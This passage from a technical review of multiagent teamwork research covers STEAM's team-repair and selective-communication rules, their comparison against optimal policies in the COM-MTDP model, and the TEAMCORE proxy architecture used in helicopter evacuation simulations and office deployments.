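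STEAM makes the same diagnosis for the company whose scout crashed, since its scouting role is critical and now unfilled. But Tambe says no repair is possible in this case. The repair plan then becomes unachievable, and STEAM starts a final team plan called complete failure, which for the attack helicopters means flying back to base. It is a team plan so that no pilot takes such a drastic step without consulting the others. The company still fails its mission, but it no longer waits indefinitely.

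However, a crashed scout doesn't always end a mission. Tambe's 1996 paper describes the same accident in a company of five helicopters, Cheetah41 to Cheetah45. Cheetah41 is both commander and scout, and Cheetah43 can also scout. When Cheetah41 crashes, Cheetah43 takes over as scout and Cheetah42, the next in the chain of command, becomes commander. Repair therefore depends on the company still having a capable pilot to spare, whether the role was empty from the start or became empty in a crash.

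The same formulas cover two other breakdowns from the early exercises. In one, a scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding area. It checked the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed. In STEAM, the waiting role has failed and no one can fill it, so the scout goes home. In the other, every pilot had run out of ammunition, but the company didn't infer that its mission was over. STEAM represents engaging the enemy as an OR-combination, so once all the pilots have reported that they can't fight, no role is left and STEAM treats the failure as beyond repair.

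Smaller failures need less repair. If a pilot loses only the teammate its role depends on, it looks for another teammate to depend on, and the rest of the team continues. A subteam first tries to repair its own plans, and its members send messages about the repair only to each other. If the subteam fails completely, its members conclude that they can't perform their role in the larger team's plan, which may then need repair.

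### When replacing a member is a mistake

The repair procedure asks whether a candidate is able and free to take the role. It does not ask whether a replacement is worth making. In 2002, Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *R-COM-MTDP*, expressed the rule as a formula. An agent in role R replaces one that has failed in role F only if

Criticality(F) − Criticality(R) > 0,

where criticality is 1 for a critical role and 0 for any other. An agent can compute this in time proportional to the size of the team. The time needed to find the best possible policy by searching all of them grows doubly exponentially with the length of the mission.

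To find out how much the shortcut hurts the team's performance, they simulated two scouts and two transport helicopters on a path with four waypoints. A transport could replace a crashed scout but could not change back, and each replacement had a cost. They tried 210 combinations of replacement cost and failure probability. In most of them, STEAM's rule did better than always replacing a lost scout or never replacing one. But when the replacement cost was high and crashes were likely, never replacing one did better.

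In *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams*, Nair, Tambe and Marsella (2003) located the fault more precisely by comparing STEAM with a benchmark policy that could choose a different response to each successive crash. The team started with three scouts and three transports. STEAM came close to the benchmark when replacement cost was low or crashes were rare. Its response to the second crash, when one scout was still flying, was optimal. After the third, no scout was left, so the scout role became critical and STEAM always assigned a replacement, even if the helicopters could no longer meet the mission deadline. Nair and colleagues concluded that the rule should take account of replacement cost and failure rate.

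STEAM leaves the initial assignment of roles to people, and that assignment also affects what repair can do. Nair and Tambe count 84 ways to divide six identical helicopters among three scouting teams and one transport team. In their model, the best division had five transports if scouts could not fail, and three if failures were likely on every route. If a designer assigns too few scouts, the team is more likely to have to convert a transport into a scout during the mission.

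### What the reuse figures measure

Tambe applied STEAM in three domains. Attack involves the helicopter company. In Transport, escort helicopters protect transport helicopters that carry troops from ships to a landing zone. In RoboCup, an international soccer tournament, Tambe's group entered the league for simulated players.

| | Attack | Transport | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest team | 8 | 16 | 11 |
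| Levels in the team hierarchy | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most subteams active at once | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Team plans | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| All rules in each agent | 1,575 | 1,333 | 454 |
| STEAM rules among them | 283 | 283 | 110 |
| Share of STEAM reused | first use | 100% | 38% |

The percentages measure how much of STEAM the agents in a new domain used, so the soccer team's 38% does not mean that programmers had to write the other 62% of its coordination. STEAM's rules make up only about a fifth of a Transport agent. Reusing all of them saved work, but the programmers still had to supply everything the rules work on, including the plans, their ending conditions, the role relations and the knowledge of who can do what.

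The 100% reuse figure is weaker evidence of generality than it looks, because Attack and Transport both involve helicopters in the same military simulator. Soccer is a harder test. *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* (Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues) later reported that 35–45% of the rules were reused there, and estimated that the players would otherwise have needed dozens of special coordination plans for communication. However, *Experiences acquired in the design of RoboCup teams* (Marsella, Adibi and colleagues) mentions in a footnote that the soccer teams did not use STEAM's team reorganization. Soccer therefore supports the generality of the rules for commitment and communication, but provides no evidence about repair.

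Counting rules also doesn't measure how well a team performs. The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and the expert pilots who set their missions evaluated them favourably. In benchmark runs of Attack, the new agents avoided almost all the old teamwork failures. These results show that STEAM worked in practice, but they don't separate its contribution from that of the agents' other skills.

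The soccer group did try to separate the two, which Marsella and colleagues considered essential to finding out whether general teamwork models can be effective. They set the cost of communication so high that the players sent no messages. Since the parts of STEAM in use worked only through messages, this effectively switched STEAM off. They played the team with and without STEAM against two opponents from the 1997 tournament, Andhill97 and Carnegie Mellon's CMUnited97.

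Tambe and colleagues report that STEAM improved their 1997 team's results. With STEAM, the team lost to Andhill97 by an average of 3.38 goals instead of 4.36, and beat CMUnited97 by an average of 3.27 instead of 1.73. Both differences were statistically significant. STEAM made no significant difference to their 1998 team's results against either opponent.

The 1998 players were better at locating themselves and the ball. In the 1997 team, defenders often couldn't tell when the ball was far enough away for them to relax. A teammate who stayed near the goal could, and its joint commitment obliged it to tell them. The 1998 defenders usually noticed for themselves, so they learned little from the message.

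## How STEAM decides when to send a message

Before sending a message, each STEAM agent weighs the message's expected benefit against the overhead and danger of sending it. Joint intentions theory obliges a pilot who learns that a team plan is over to make this mutually believed. If STEAM's pilots always did this by broadcasting, they would send messages at the start and end of every team plan in the mission. Tambe found this overhead very significant, and a radio message can also be dangerous on a battlefield. Some messages would also be redundant, such as those to soccer defenders who could already see that the ball was far away.

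Tambe argues that an agent can skip a message without violating joint intentions theory, because the theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief but doesn't prescribe messages as the means. If every pilot in a formation can see that it has reached a waypoint, they can reach mutual belief without the overhead of a message. But a STEAM agent also stays silent when a teammate has probably noticed but may not have, and the team may then never reach mutual belief.

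### The decision tree

Suppose a pilot notices a fact that ends a team plan. The rule uses four quantities, all measured for the team as a whole:

- B is the benefit of ending the plan.
- τ is the probability that teammates lack the fact.
- Cmt is the miscoordination cost, the loss if some members find out only later.
- Cc is the cost of sending the message.

If the pilot says nothing, the team gets B with probability 1 − τ and B − Cmt with probability τ. The expected utility of silence is therefore

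(1 − τ)B + τ(B − Cmt) = B − τ·Cmt.

If the pilot sends the message, STEAM assumes that it arrives, so the team gets B − Cc. Sending is better when B − Cc > B − τ·Cmt, which simplifies to

τ·Cmt > Cc.

B cancels out, so nobody has to decide how much the end of a plan is worth. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | τ | Cmt | Cc | τ·Cmt | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reaches a waypoint in clear weather | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
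| A pilot sees an enemy tank on the route | 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| The company reaches a waypoint in fog | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A pilot sees a tank, but the enemy can locate transmitters | 0.1 | 50 | 6 | 5 | No |

The first two rows follow Tambe's examples. The teammates have probably noticed both the waypoint and the tank, but missing the tank would do ten times as much damage. The rule also covers the last survivor of a company, which might otherwise need a special exception. The survivor has nobody left to inform, so τ is zero and it stops transmitting.

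In Tambe's pseudo-code, an agent that decides not to send a message still updates its own copy of the team state as if everyone knew the fact. The agent only creates messages about facts that are not already in its team state, so a pilot that wrongly assumes its teammates have seen something has no reason to reconsider later.

### Starting a plan, and uncertain endings

Agents use the same reasoning at the start of a plan. If γ is the probability that the team is not yet jointly committed to the plan, and Cme is the cost of starting without that commitment, an agent goes through the exchange of requests and confirmations only if

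γ·Cme > Cc.

Otherwise it simply starts, on the assumption that its teammates are doing the same.

Endings can be less clear-cut than the tree assumes. A pilot may see a tank without being sure that it threatens the route. Let δ be the probability that the event really does end the plan, and let Cn be a nuisance cost, which the team pays if a false alarm makes it abandon a good plan. Silence now has an expected loss of δ·τ·Cmt, because missing the fact does harm only if the plan is really over. A message has an expected loss of Cc + (1 − δ)Cn. The pilot should send it if

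δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ)Cn.

When δ is 1, the rule is the same as the original one. When δ is small and false alarms do a lot of harm, the pilot doesn't send the message, even if it's about something that could be serious.

Tambe therefore added a weaker message, which warns of a threat to the plan without telling the team to end it. The warning has no nuisance cost, but its benefit is lower, B − Cε instead of B. For the tank in the table, suppose (again with invented numbers) that δ is 0.5, Cn is 4 and Cε is 0.3. The expected loss is then 2.5 for silence, 4 for a message ending the plan and 2.3 for a warning, so the pilot sends the warning.

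Pilots also send this message when they fail in their own roles. If one helicopter runs out of ammunition, the other pilots need to know, but a message ending the plan would be wrong because the attack can continue. In an OR-combination, where one working member is enough, STEAM makes δ inversely proportional to the size of the team, so losing one pilot threatens a company of three more than a company of eight.

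### Low, medium and high

STEAM rates every quantity as low, medium or high instead of calculating with figures like these, and it uses rules to combine the ratings. Under one sample rule, silence has a medium expected loss when Cmt is high and τ is low. Under another, STEAM sends the message when that loss is medium and the message cost is low.

The designers supply all the costs as domain knowledge. Agents estimate the probabilities with some help from the designers. To estimate τ, an agent assumes that its teammates have the same sensors, so it expects those beside it to see whatever it sees. It can't work out who is listening to which radio channel, so the designers have to provide that.

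An agent estimates γ from how it chose the new plan and who took part in the previous one. If it picked the new plan at random from several equally good ones, γ is high because its teammates may have picked differently. γ is also high if only some members of the new team took part in the previous plan, for example when a subteam rejoins the company. If there was only one option and everyone in the new team took part in the previous team plan, γ is low because they ended that plan with mutual belief and will probably move on together.

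Agents in the same team sometimes differ in their estimates of whether everyone is committed to a plan. An agent that wrongly expects everyone to be committed starts the plan, then stops to go through the message exchange when it receives unexpected requests. If an agent wrongly expects that some teammates aren't committed, it waits for requests that never come. When it receives messages from a later stage, it searches ahead through its plans to catch up with the others.

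### Cautious, balanced and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rule by building three versions of the helicopter company with the same cost settings. Balanced agents used the full calculation. Cautious agents always communicated, while reckless agents sent a message only when the cost of miscoordination was high, regardless of how likely their teammates were to be uninformed.

Teams of four flew the attack mission under normal conditions and in five variants. In the first, everyone heard the messages from the commander's superiors, which normally only the commander heard. The second also raised the message cost from low to medium. The third kept both changes and lowered the priority of attacking simultaneously to medium. The fourth was the normal mission in poor visibility, when pilots might misjudge distances. The fifth combined poor visibility with an option to halt at certain points along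 the way.

The balanced team completed the mission every time. It could send fewer messages in the first three variants and more in the last two. For example, without a rule written for bad weather, its pilots began to report waypoints when visibility was poor. Once they had the choice, they also exchanged messages to agree on whether to halt or fly on.

The cautious team also completed the mission every time, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages and did not cut back in the variants where fewer were needed. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because no one sent a message when the cost of miscoordination was only medium, even though teammates very probably lacked the information. In the variant with shared radio channels, which Tambe had designed to get this team past that point, it reached the battle position but got stuck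 there because its members did not send other necessary messages.

He then increased the size of the teams, running each version on the same computer. The cautious team again sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced one, or more, and the simulation ran slower than real time with more than six cautious agents in Attack or seven in Transport. In Attack, cautious agents sent more messages in the phases when the company was working together more closely (a correlation of 0.80). For balanced agents the correlation was −0.34, because they sent few messages while cooperation was going smoothly.

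In the Transport test, the reckless team completed its mission with just one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. Tambe acknowledged that STEAM's rule could be improved. When he changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team still performed properly, but the reckless team did not.

These runs show that the calculation is better than always sending messages and safer than rarely sending them. Tambe did not compare it with another selective rule, such as a programmer's list of which messages matter, so the runs can't show how close the balanced team came to the best possible policy.

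Tambe's results also provide little evidence about much larger teams. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), which proposes a learning-based alternative, argues that establishing joint belief among many widely distributed agents would usually require enough communication to create a bottleneck. It objects in particular to STEAM's requirement that all team members renew their commitments when replanning. Tambe's largest team had sixteen members, and subteams kept some of the traffic local, so his results don't refute this objection.

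### A model for finding the best policy

Five years later, Pynadath and Tambe built a mathematical model in which they could compare STEAM with an optimum. They called it the Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem, or COM-MTDP. It extends the Markov decision process to several agents that each see only part of the world and can send one another messages. For a team α, it has eight components:

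| Component | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, such as the positions of helicopters and enemies |
| Aα | The actions each agent can take to change the world |
| Σα | The messages each agent can send |
| P | The probability that the agents' combined actions lead from one state to another |
| Ωα | The observations each agent can make |
| Oα | The probability of those observations, given the state and the latest actions |
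| Bα | The agents' possible beliefs, based on everything they have seen and heard |
| R | One reward shared by the whole team, including the cost of messages |

At each step, every agent makes an observation, updates its beliefs and chooses a message. After hearing from the others, it updates its beliefs again and then acts. Each agent therefore needs one policy for messages and another for actions. The value of the team's policies is the total reward the team can expect up to a time limit T.

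In this model, a message can earn a reward only indirectly, by changing what teammates believe and therefore what they do. Mutual belief also has no value in itself, so a team should pursue it only where doing so leads to better results. This departs sharply from joint intentions theory.

Pynadath and Tambe then asked how hard it is to find the best policies. The answer depends on what the agents can observe and on whether messages are free:

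| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent can identify the state of the world by itself | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents can identify it by combining their observations | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even their combined observations may leave it uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

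A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take much longer to solve. For problems in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

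Free messages make such a difference because they let agents report everything they see at every step. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no other policy does better. A team that shares everything can match any team that withholds some information, because it can work out what each member of that team would have believed and act the same way. With everything shared, the team can decide as a single decision-maker with all the sensors would.

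Without free messages, each agent's policy must specify an action for every history the agent might experience. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each of ten steps and then chooses between two actions. It could experience 2,046 different histories, so it has 2 to the power of 2,046 possible policies, not counting its teammates'.

Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, prove that COM-MTDP is equivalent to a slightly earlier model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (DEC-POMDP), if agents remember everything they see and hear. Seuken and Zilberstein consider the DEC-POMDP, which treats messages as ordinary actions, the cleaner of the two. They also explain that, given the NEXP results, solving such a problem exactly takes doubly exponential time in the worst case if NEXP is larger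 than its deterministic counterpart, EXP, as most complexity theorists believe.

### Measuring STEAM against the optimum

For their comparison, Pynadath and Tambe simulated two helicopters flying to the same destination past a hidden enemy radar. The escort can destroy the radar when it reaches it, but the transport can't and has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows the radar is gone. The transport may notice the destruction by itself, depending on its distance and the visibility. The escort's only decision is whether to tell the transport. If it stays silent and the transport hasn't noticed, the transport flies low all the way and arrives late, which reduces the team's reward.

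They varied the visibility and the message cost, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations. In each, they tested STEAM with a low and a medium miscoordination cost, an escort that never sends a message, and the policy of Jennings's GRATE*, in which the escort always announces its success. They measured how much each policy lost compared with a "locally optimal" one. Under this policy, the escort also decides whether to send a message only when it learns that the radar is gone, but it decides by an exact calculation.

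| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| STEAM, low miscoordination cost | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium miscoordination cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always announce (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |

The policy of always announcing did worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport could observe the information without being told, and the policy of never announcing did worst in the opposite conditions. On average, the two policies did almost equally badly. STEAM mostly followed whichever policy was better at the time, and its average loss was about half theirs or less.

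The weakness of STEAM's decision rule is that τ and Cmt each have a single value for each goal. For any given visibility and message cost, a STEAM escort therefore either always announces its success or never does. The locally optimal escort also considers where the transport is. Even a high-cost message is worth sending if the transport still has a long way to fly, because it can then fly the rest at full speed. STEAM's inequality rightly compares the expected cost of miscoordination with the message cost, but Pynadath and Tambe call it a crude approximation of the exact calculation, which considers every possible past and future.

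With a medium miscoordination cost, STEAM tended to send too many messages when visibility was poor and the communication cost was high. Researchers had earlier noticed excessive communication in a more realistic transport mission, apparently the one in which the reckless team succeeded, but had treated it as an exception. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the conditions and found that the problem was general.

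In many of the combinations, the locally optimal escort sometimes left the transport uninformed. On average, the team did better by occasionally failing to reach mutual belief than by always sending the messages needed to reach it. This supports Tambe's decision to make communication selective, but it weakens his argument that selective communication is only a way to reach mutual belief with fewer messages.

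A search through all possible policies found a still better one. When visibility was good, the escort waited one step after destroying the radar and watched how far the transport moved. It sent the message only if the transport was still flying slowly, a sign that it hadn't noticed the radar was gone. A STEAM agent can't wait and watch like this because it decides only once, when it first learns the fact. But waiting improved little on the locally optimal policy, by 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most.

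### Why agents can't just compute the best policy

Finding the globally optimal policy took more than 150 minutes each time, for a problem with two helicopters, one message and 2,178 possible states of the world. Finding the locally optimal policy took less than five seconds, but that time can grow as (|S|·|Ωα|)^T, where |S| is the number of states, |Ωα| is the number of combined observations and T is the length of the mission. STEAM's inequality takes the same short time to evaluate whatever the size of the problem. An agent that has to decide in the middle of a large mission may therefore do better with STEAM's approximation than with an optimum it can't compute in time.

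An exact calculation also requires probabilities and rewards that designers may not have in advance. The comparison covers only one decision by one of two agents, with a perfect radio link. Pynadath and Tambe expect the inflexible policies to lose more when a mission contains many such decisions, but they did not test this.

Better algorithms and computers have extended the range of exact solutions only modestly. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) reports times for a standard small problem in which two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agents can listen for the tiger or open a door, but they can't talk to each other. An exact solver needed about one second to plan eight steps, six seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten. On a box-pushing problem, it used up its 16 gigabytes of memory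 at five steps. When the agents could share information in some situations, Al-Husseini and colleagues solved the same two cases in about a second or less, although the general problem remains NEXP-complete.

Engineers therefore still use rules like STEAM's. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) applies one to simulated search-and-rescue teams in which some members use language models to plan. An agent sends a message only if its value to the team outweighs the resources needed to deliver it. A coordinator regularly broadcasts what the team knows, so the agent has to guess less about its teammates than a STEAM agent does. The agent also doesn't assume that messages will arrive, and it sends the more valuable ones in a form more likely to survive a bad radio link. These teams met the same mission targets as teams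 that sent carefully tuned regular reports, but used the radio channel 1.2 to 8.5 times less.

Rezazadeh and colleagues also tested how accurate the values have to be, which matters for STEAM because it rates them only as low, medium or high. The teams usually kept their advantage even when the values were typically wrong by a factor of seven, or right only to the nearest power of ten. An error matters only if it changes whether a message is sent. In the first table above, the expected loss from not reporting the tank is 5 and the message costs 2, so the pilot would still report it if a designer set the miscoordination cost at half its true value. But in the search missions, the teams lost their advantage when the values ignored what a message was about. STEAM's three coarse levels may therefore have done less harm than its use of the same miscoordination cost for a goal regardless of where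 the transport was.

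## TEAMCORE: adding a teamwork proxy to existing agents

STEAM's rules sat inside each agent, so programmers adding another laboratory's database or route planner to a team would have had to get access to that program's code and rewrite the rules in its language. TEAMCORE instead gives each agent a proxy, a separate program that contains STEAM and the team's plans.

Pynadath and colleagues describe the proxy as purely social. It exchanges messages with the other proxies and with its own agent, but it has no sensors and can't fly a helicopter or plan a route. The agent needs no information about the team.

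Jennings's GRATE* had already made a similar separation, keeping its cooperation module fairly distinct from the problem-solving program, but it could not give a failed member's role to another agent. The Open Agent Architecture, another well-known system of the time, connected agents through a central program with a shared message board. Tambe and colleagues object that such a program can become a bottleneck, and that the whole system fails if the program fails. TEAMCORE instead spreads coordination over all the proxies. Pynadath and colleagues considered letting one proxy serve several agents, which would reduce the number of messages but increase the proxy's workload and the damage if it failed.

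### The team-oriented program

TEAMCORE's main test was a simulated evacuation of civilians from a hostile area. A human commander gives the locations of the landing zone, a safe area and other points along the way. Helicopters fly to the landing zone in formation, pick up the civilians and take them to safety. Meanwhile, the team must plan routes around known obstacles and look up enemy threats.

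The team had eleven agents. Eight were helicopter pilots from Tambe's group, four for escorts and four for transports. Philip Cohen, who had helped create joint intentions theory, and his group at the Oregon Graduate Institute supplied QuickSet, the commander's interface. Katia Sycara's group at Carnegie Mellon supplied the route planner, and Steve Minton's group at the Information Sciences Institute supplied Ariadne, which retrieves information about threats. The agents used C++, Lisp and Soar, ran on Windows NT or Unix, and had no teamwork abilities of their own.

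To turn existing agents into a team, a designer writes a team-oriented program. Gil Tidhar introduced this term in 1993 at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute to describe specifying a team's behaviour through mutual beliefs, joint plans and organizational structure. His method could automatically expand a team plan into individual plans that already contained the messages for basic coordination. TEAMCORE's proxies instead work out which messages to send during the mission. Pynadath and colleagues also point out that Tidhar paid little attention to reusing agents from other architectures, which was the main purpose of their own work.

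A team-oriented program has three parts. The plan hierarchy breaks the overall goal down into smaller plans, with conditions for starting and ending each of them. The organization hierarchy is a tree of teams, subteams and individual roles, and states what capabilities each one needs. Finally, the designer assigns a team or role to every plan, and agents to the roles. Part of the evacuation program looks like this:

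| Plan | Team or role | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the civilians | Whole team | All eleven |
| Obtain the commander's orders | Orders obtainer | QuickSet |
| Plan the routes | Route planner | Carnegie Mellon's route planner |
| Look up threats | Safety information obtainer | Ariadne |
| Fly the planned route | Whole team | All eleven |
| Hide and observe at the landing zone | Escort subteam | Four escort pilots |
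| Pick up the civilians | Transport subteam | Four transport pilots |

The plan hierarchy stops where an agent can do the work by itself. The designer only names the goal of obtaining orders, because QuickSet has its own way of getting them from the commander. The designer could therefore replace QuickSet with a different interface and keep the rest of the program.

The designer also has to state any constraints between plans that run at the same time. For example, the transports can't start picking up civilians until the escorts have reached their hidden positions and begun observing. The proxies use this constraint to generate the messages that tell the transports when to begin. They also generate the messages for starting and ending team plans, so the designer doesn't have to write any coordination messages. The designer doesn't have to write a procedure for replacing a lost helicopter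 either.

A graphical tool shows the plans, the organization and the available agents side by side. Each role inherits the requirements of the plans it serves. When a programmer tried to give the role of obtaining orders to the route planner, the tool showed a crossed-out icon because the planner lacked a required capability. Once the assignments are complete, the tool writes them to a file that the proxies can run.

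### How the team gets a route

Before the mission, a second tool, KARMA, takes the program and looks for agents that can fill its roles. It queries directory services, which can find only agents whose abilities somebody has described. For example, the route planner's description specifies that it plans a route from a start and an end point in latitude and longitude and returns a list of points. KARMA, the developer or both then match the agents to the roles. *Building dynamic agent organizations in cyberspace* (Tambe, Pynadath and Chauvat, 2000) presents KARMA and the proxies as a framework for assembling such teams rapidly.

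During the mission, the proxies first commit to the plan under STEAM's rules. The route planner's proxy then sends the planner a request with the two end points, written in KQML, a language for messages between agents. The planner replies with a list of points, which is at first a private belief of its proxy. The proxy sends the route to the other proxies, which add it to their copies of the team state. The pilots' proxies can now instruct the pilots to fly it.

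The planner only answers requests, but a team also needs some information that it hasn't requested. A pilot agent may see a helicopter crash but have no record of which helicopters belong to its team. Its proxy has the list of members and the team's plans but can't see the crash. This problem didn't arise when STEAM was part of the pilot.

A TEAMCORE proxy uses monitoring requests to learn about relevant events from its agent. It compares the conditions for ending each team plan with a description of what the agent can observe, and asks the agent to watch for the ones that match. If the agent reports that a helicopter has crashed, the proxy records this as a private belief and follows STEAM's usual rules to decide whether to inform the team.

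The 1999 version sent a monitoring request to every agent that could watch for a condition. This is useful if one of them might miss the event, but otherwise wastes their effort. Pynadath and colleagues had not yet found a good way to decide how many agents should watch.

### Results of the evacuation

The proxies generated the correct requests, and the team evacuated the civilians. By Tambe and colleagues' count, the program contained about 40 team plans, and the eleven proxies exchanged about 100 messages to carry it out. The researchers often demonstrated the system outside their laboratory.

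TEAMCORE's developers tried to estimate how much programming it had saved. By the method Tambe had used for the attack helicopters, the 18 joint goals of the 1999 program would have needed 54 coordination plans. In the extreme case, where each combination of communication costs and rewards needs its own plan, the total passes a hundred. For the 40 team plans of the 2000 version, Tambe and colleagues assume about ten coordination plans each, which gives hundreds in total. These estimates have the same weakness as Tambe's earlier one, because nobody wrote the alternative program. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge that they need more rigorous experiments, including a comparison of programming effort with other techniques.

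To add the route planner, the last agent to join, the programmers made it a member of the team and added one branch to the plan hierarchy. STEAM already supported most of the communication, so the coding consisted mainly of specifying the planner's message formats and the constraints on its task. TEAMCORE thus removed most of the coordination work, but someone still had to describe each new agent's interface in detail.

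Some of the agents also had to be changed. QuickSet and the route planner gave positions in latitude and longitude, but the pilots used a different coordinate system, so the researchers changed the pilots' code. The route planner was designed for tanks, and its routes could have points less than 10 metres apart, which made the helicopters fly jerkily. Its developers had to change it to produce fewer points. Both changes were possible only because the agents' developers were available to help. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that proxies could detect such mismatches at run time and call on a translator agent, but they had not built this.

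There is even less evidence about failures. If a helicopter drops out, the proxies are supposed to give its role to another member with similar capabilities, even if the team-oriented program has no instructions for doing so. Tambe and colleagues describe this behaviour but give no results for it, and the 1999 paper leaves tests with different numbers and types of failure to future work. The team had only one QuickSet, one route planner and one Ariadne, so there was no obvious substitute if one of these failed.

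### Adapting to slow agents, watching operators and busy people

The eleven agents had little in common except their proxies, and the researchers soon wanted to include people as well. Pynadath, Tambe and Kaminka (2001) explain in *Adaptive Infrastructures for Agent Integration* that the members differed in their capabilities, their performance and the information they needed. The general teamwork rules were the same for everyone, so the researchers added ways for the proxies to adapt these rules.

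One adaptation deals with agents that respond too slowly. Ariadne can report whether there are missiles along a route. If there are, the helicopters fly above the missiles' range, but more slowly. The team could save the query time by always flying high. In Tambe and colleagues' experiment, the query was worth making only if Ariadne answered within about 15 seconds. When it took longer, the proxies skipped the query, which shortened the mission.

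The proxies do this by comparing the expected utility of different sequences of plans. The designer marks some plans as optional and supplies the probabilities and values for the comparison. Only two of the 40 plans, apparently route planning and the threat query, were optional, so the proxies had four sequences to choose from.

In route planning, for example, suppose with invented numbers that the original route has a 40% chance of crossing a no-fly zone, and that the flight is worth 100 on a clear route but 60 on one that crosses the zone. Without planning, its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. If the planner can always find a way around the zone, planning raises this to 100, minus the value lost to delay. The proxies should therefore use the planner only if that loss is below 16. They repeat the comparison if the planner is slower than expected, and may abandon planning halfway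 through.

STEAM's repair rules don't cover an agent like this, which is still working but has become a burden. The proxies respond by doing without its contribution. This works for optional plans, but if an essential agent is slow, the team still has to wait for it.

A second adaptation helps people monitor the mission. STEAM's proxies don't send a message when it would burden the team more than it helps, which makes it hard for operators to tell what the team is doing. A monitoring proxy therefore infers which plan the team has reached from the messages that the other proxies already exchange when they start or end a team plan. This avoids the excessive traffic that would result if every proxy continually reported its state. Since the team can begin some plans without any messages, the messages the monitor receives may fit several plans.

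The monitor can rule out some of these by learning where in a mission messages normally occur. If the proxies have always exchanged messages before starting a certain plan, and the monitor has detected none, the team has probably not started that plan. Tambe and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of possible plans once the monitor had learned the pattern from earlier runs. Learning during a run helped less because some exchanges come late in the mission.

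Even so, operators often complained that they couldn't tell whether the helicopters were still flying or had begun their operations at the landing zone. The proxies then changed their model of communication costs and benefits so that they would always exchange messages before starting the landing-zone plan. This added one exchange, the twenty-fourth in the mission, but reduced the ambiguity from the sixteenth onwards, because the monitor could infer that the team had not begun work at the landing zone until the new exchange occurred. The operators' need for information changed how the team communicated, even though they didn't take part in the mission.

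The proxies also had to decide how to reach their own members. In the evacuation, they sent an agent every message the plans required, without considering the expense or effort. People in an office are harder to reach. A message on a person's screen is almost free, but she may not be at her desk. A message to her handheld computer may incur a fee, and sending a colleague to tell her is reliable but takes up the colleague's time.

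The proxy represents the reliability of each channel by a number λ. The probability that a message arrives within time t is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

so a channel with a larger λ delivers messages sooner on average. The proxy begins with the screen. If the user doesn't acknowledge the message, the proxy considers another channel and uses it if the increase in the probability of reaching her, multiplied by the value of the message, exceeds the channel's cost.

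Suppose a message to her handheld computer would raise the chance of reaching her before a meeting from 40% to 95%, and sending it carries a penalty of 3 (these numbers are also invented). If the message is worth 10 because the meeting has moved to another building, the expected gain is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so the proxy sends it. If the meeting is only starting five minutes late and the message is worth 4, the gain is 2.2, so the proxy doesn't send it. STEAM's calculation for messages between proxies instead assumes that every message arrives.

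Users train the proxy by telling it whether a channel was appropriate and whether the message arrived in time, and it adjusts the cost or reliability it assigns to the channel. In a preliminary test with hypothetical messages, most of these values settled after a series of examples, and the cost of using the screen stayed very low. The proxy's choices of channel appeared correct, although Tambe and colleagues say the accuracy of the final values is hard to judge. They had not yet tested whether people with such a proxy worked together better than people without one.

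### Filling a role by volunteering or by auction

In the evacuation, the designer decided before the mission which agent would fill each role. Pynadath and colleagues wanted the proxies to choose the team's members and structure at run time by comparing the plans' requirements with the agents' capabilities. The proxies could not do this in 1999 because the language for describing capabilities was incomplete. The approach also assumed that some available agent would meet each plan's exact requirements.

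Proxies could volunteer for a role during a mission, and in the earlier versions, according to Scerri and colleagues, the first volunteer got it. This is quick, since nobody has to compare candidates, and it does little harm if the candidates are much alike, as the four transport pilots were. But if the candidates are people and robots with different skills in different places, the first volunteer may be a poor choice.

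The researchers later added auctions, in which candidates bid for a role and the team compares the bids before choosing. *Electric Elves: Agent Technology for Supporting Human Organizations* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes an auction used in Electric Elves, a deployment of TEAMCORE in the researchers' own offices with proxies for nine people. Each week, the system asked everyone who attended the project meeting how capable and willing they were to present at the next one. It then compiled the bids, selected a presenter and notified everybody.

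An auction for one role among nine people is easy to run, but if a hundred members each bid for a hundred roles, the team has to handle 10,000 bids, many of which may soon be out of date. Scerri and colleagues rule out auctions for large distributed teams because of this load, though they give no measurements of it. A team could reduce the load by inviting only a few suitable members to bid, but it would then need another way to decide whom to invite.

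Neither method helps the team improve a mediocre assignment. Scerri and colleagues observe that coordination systems that can reallocate roles usually do so only after a member has completely failed, and this is true of STEAM's repair rules. Suppose a paramedic is driving across a city to an injured person when a colleague finishes a job a street away from the patient. The colleague should take over, but the paramedic hasn't failed, so nothing triggers the proxies to look for a replacement.

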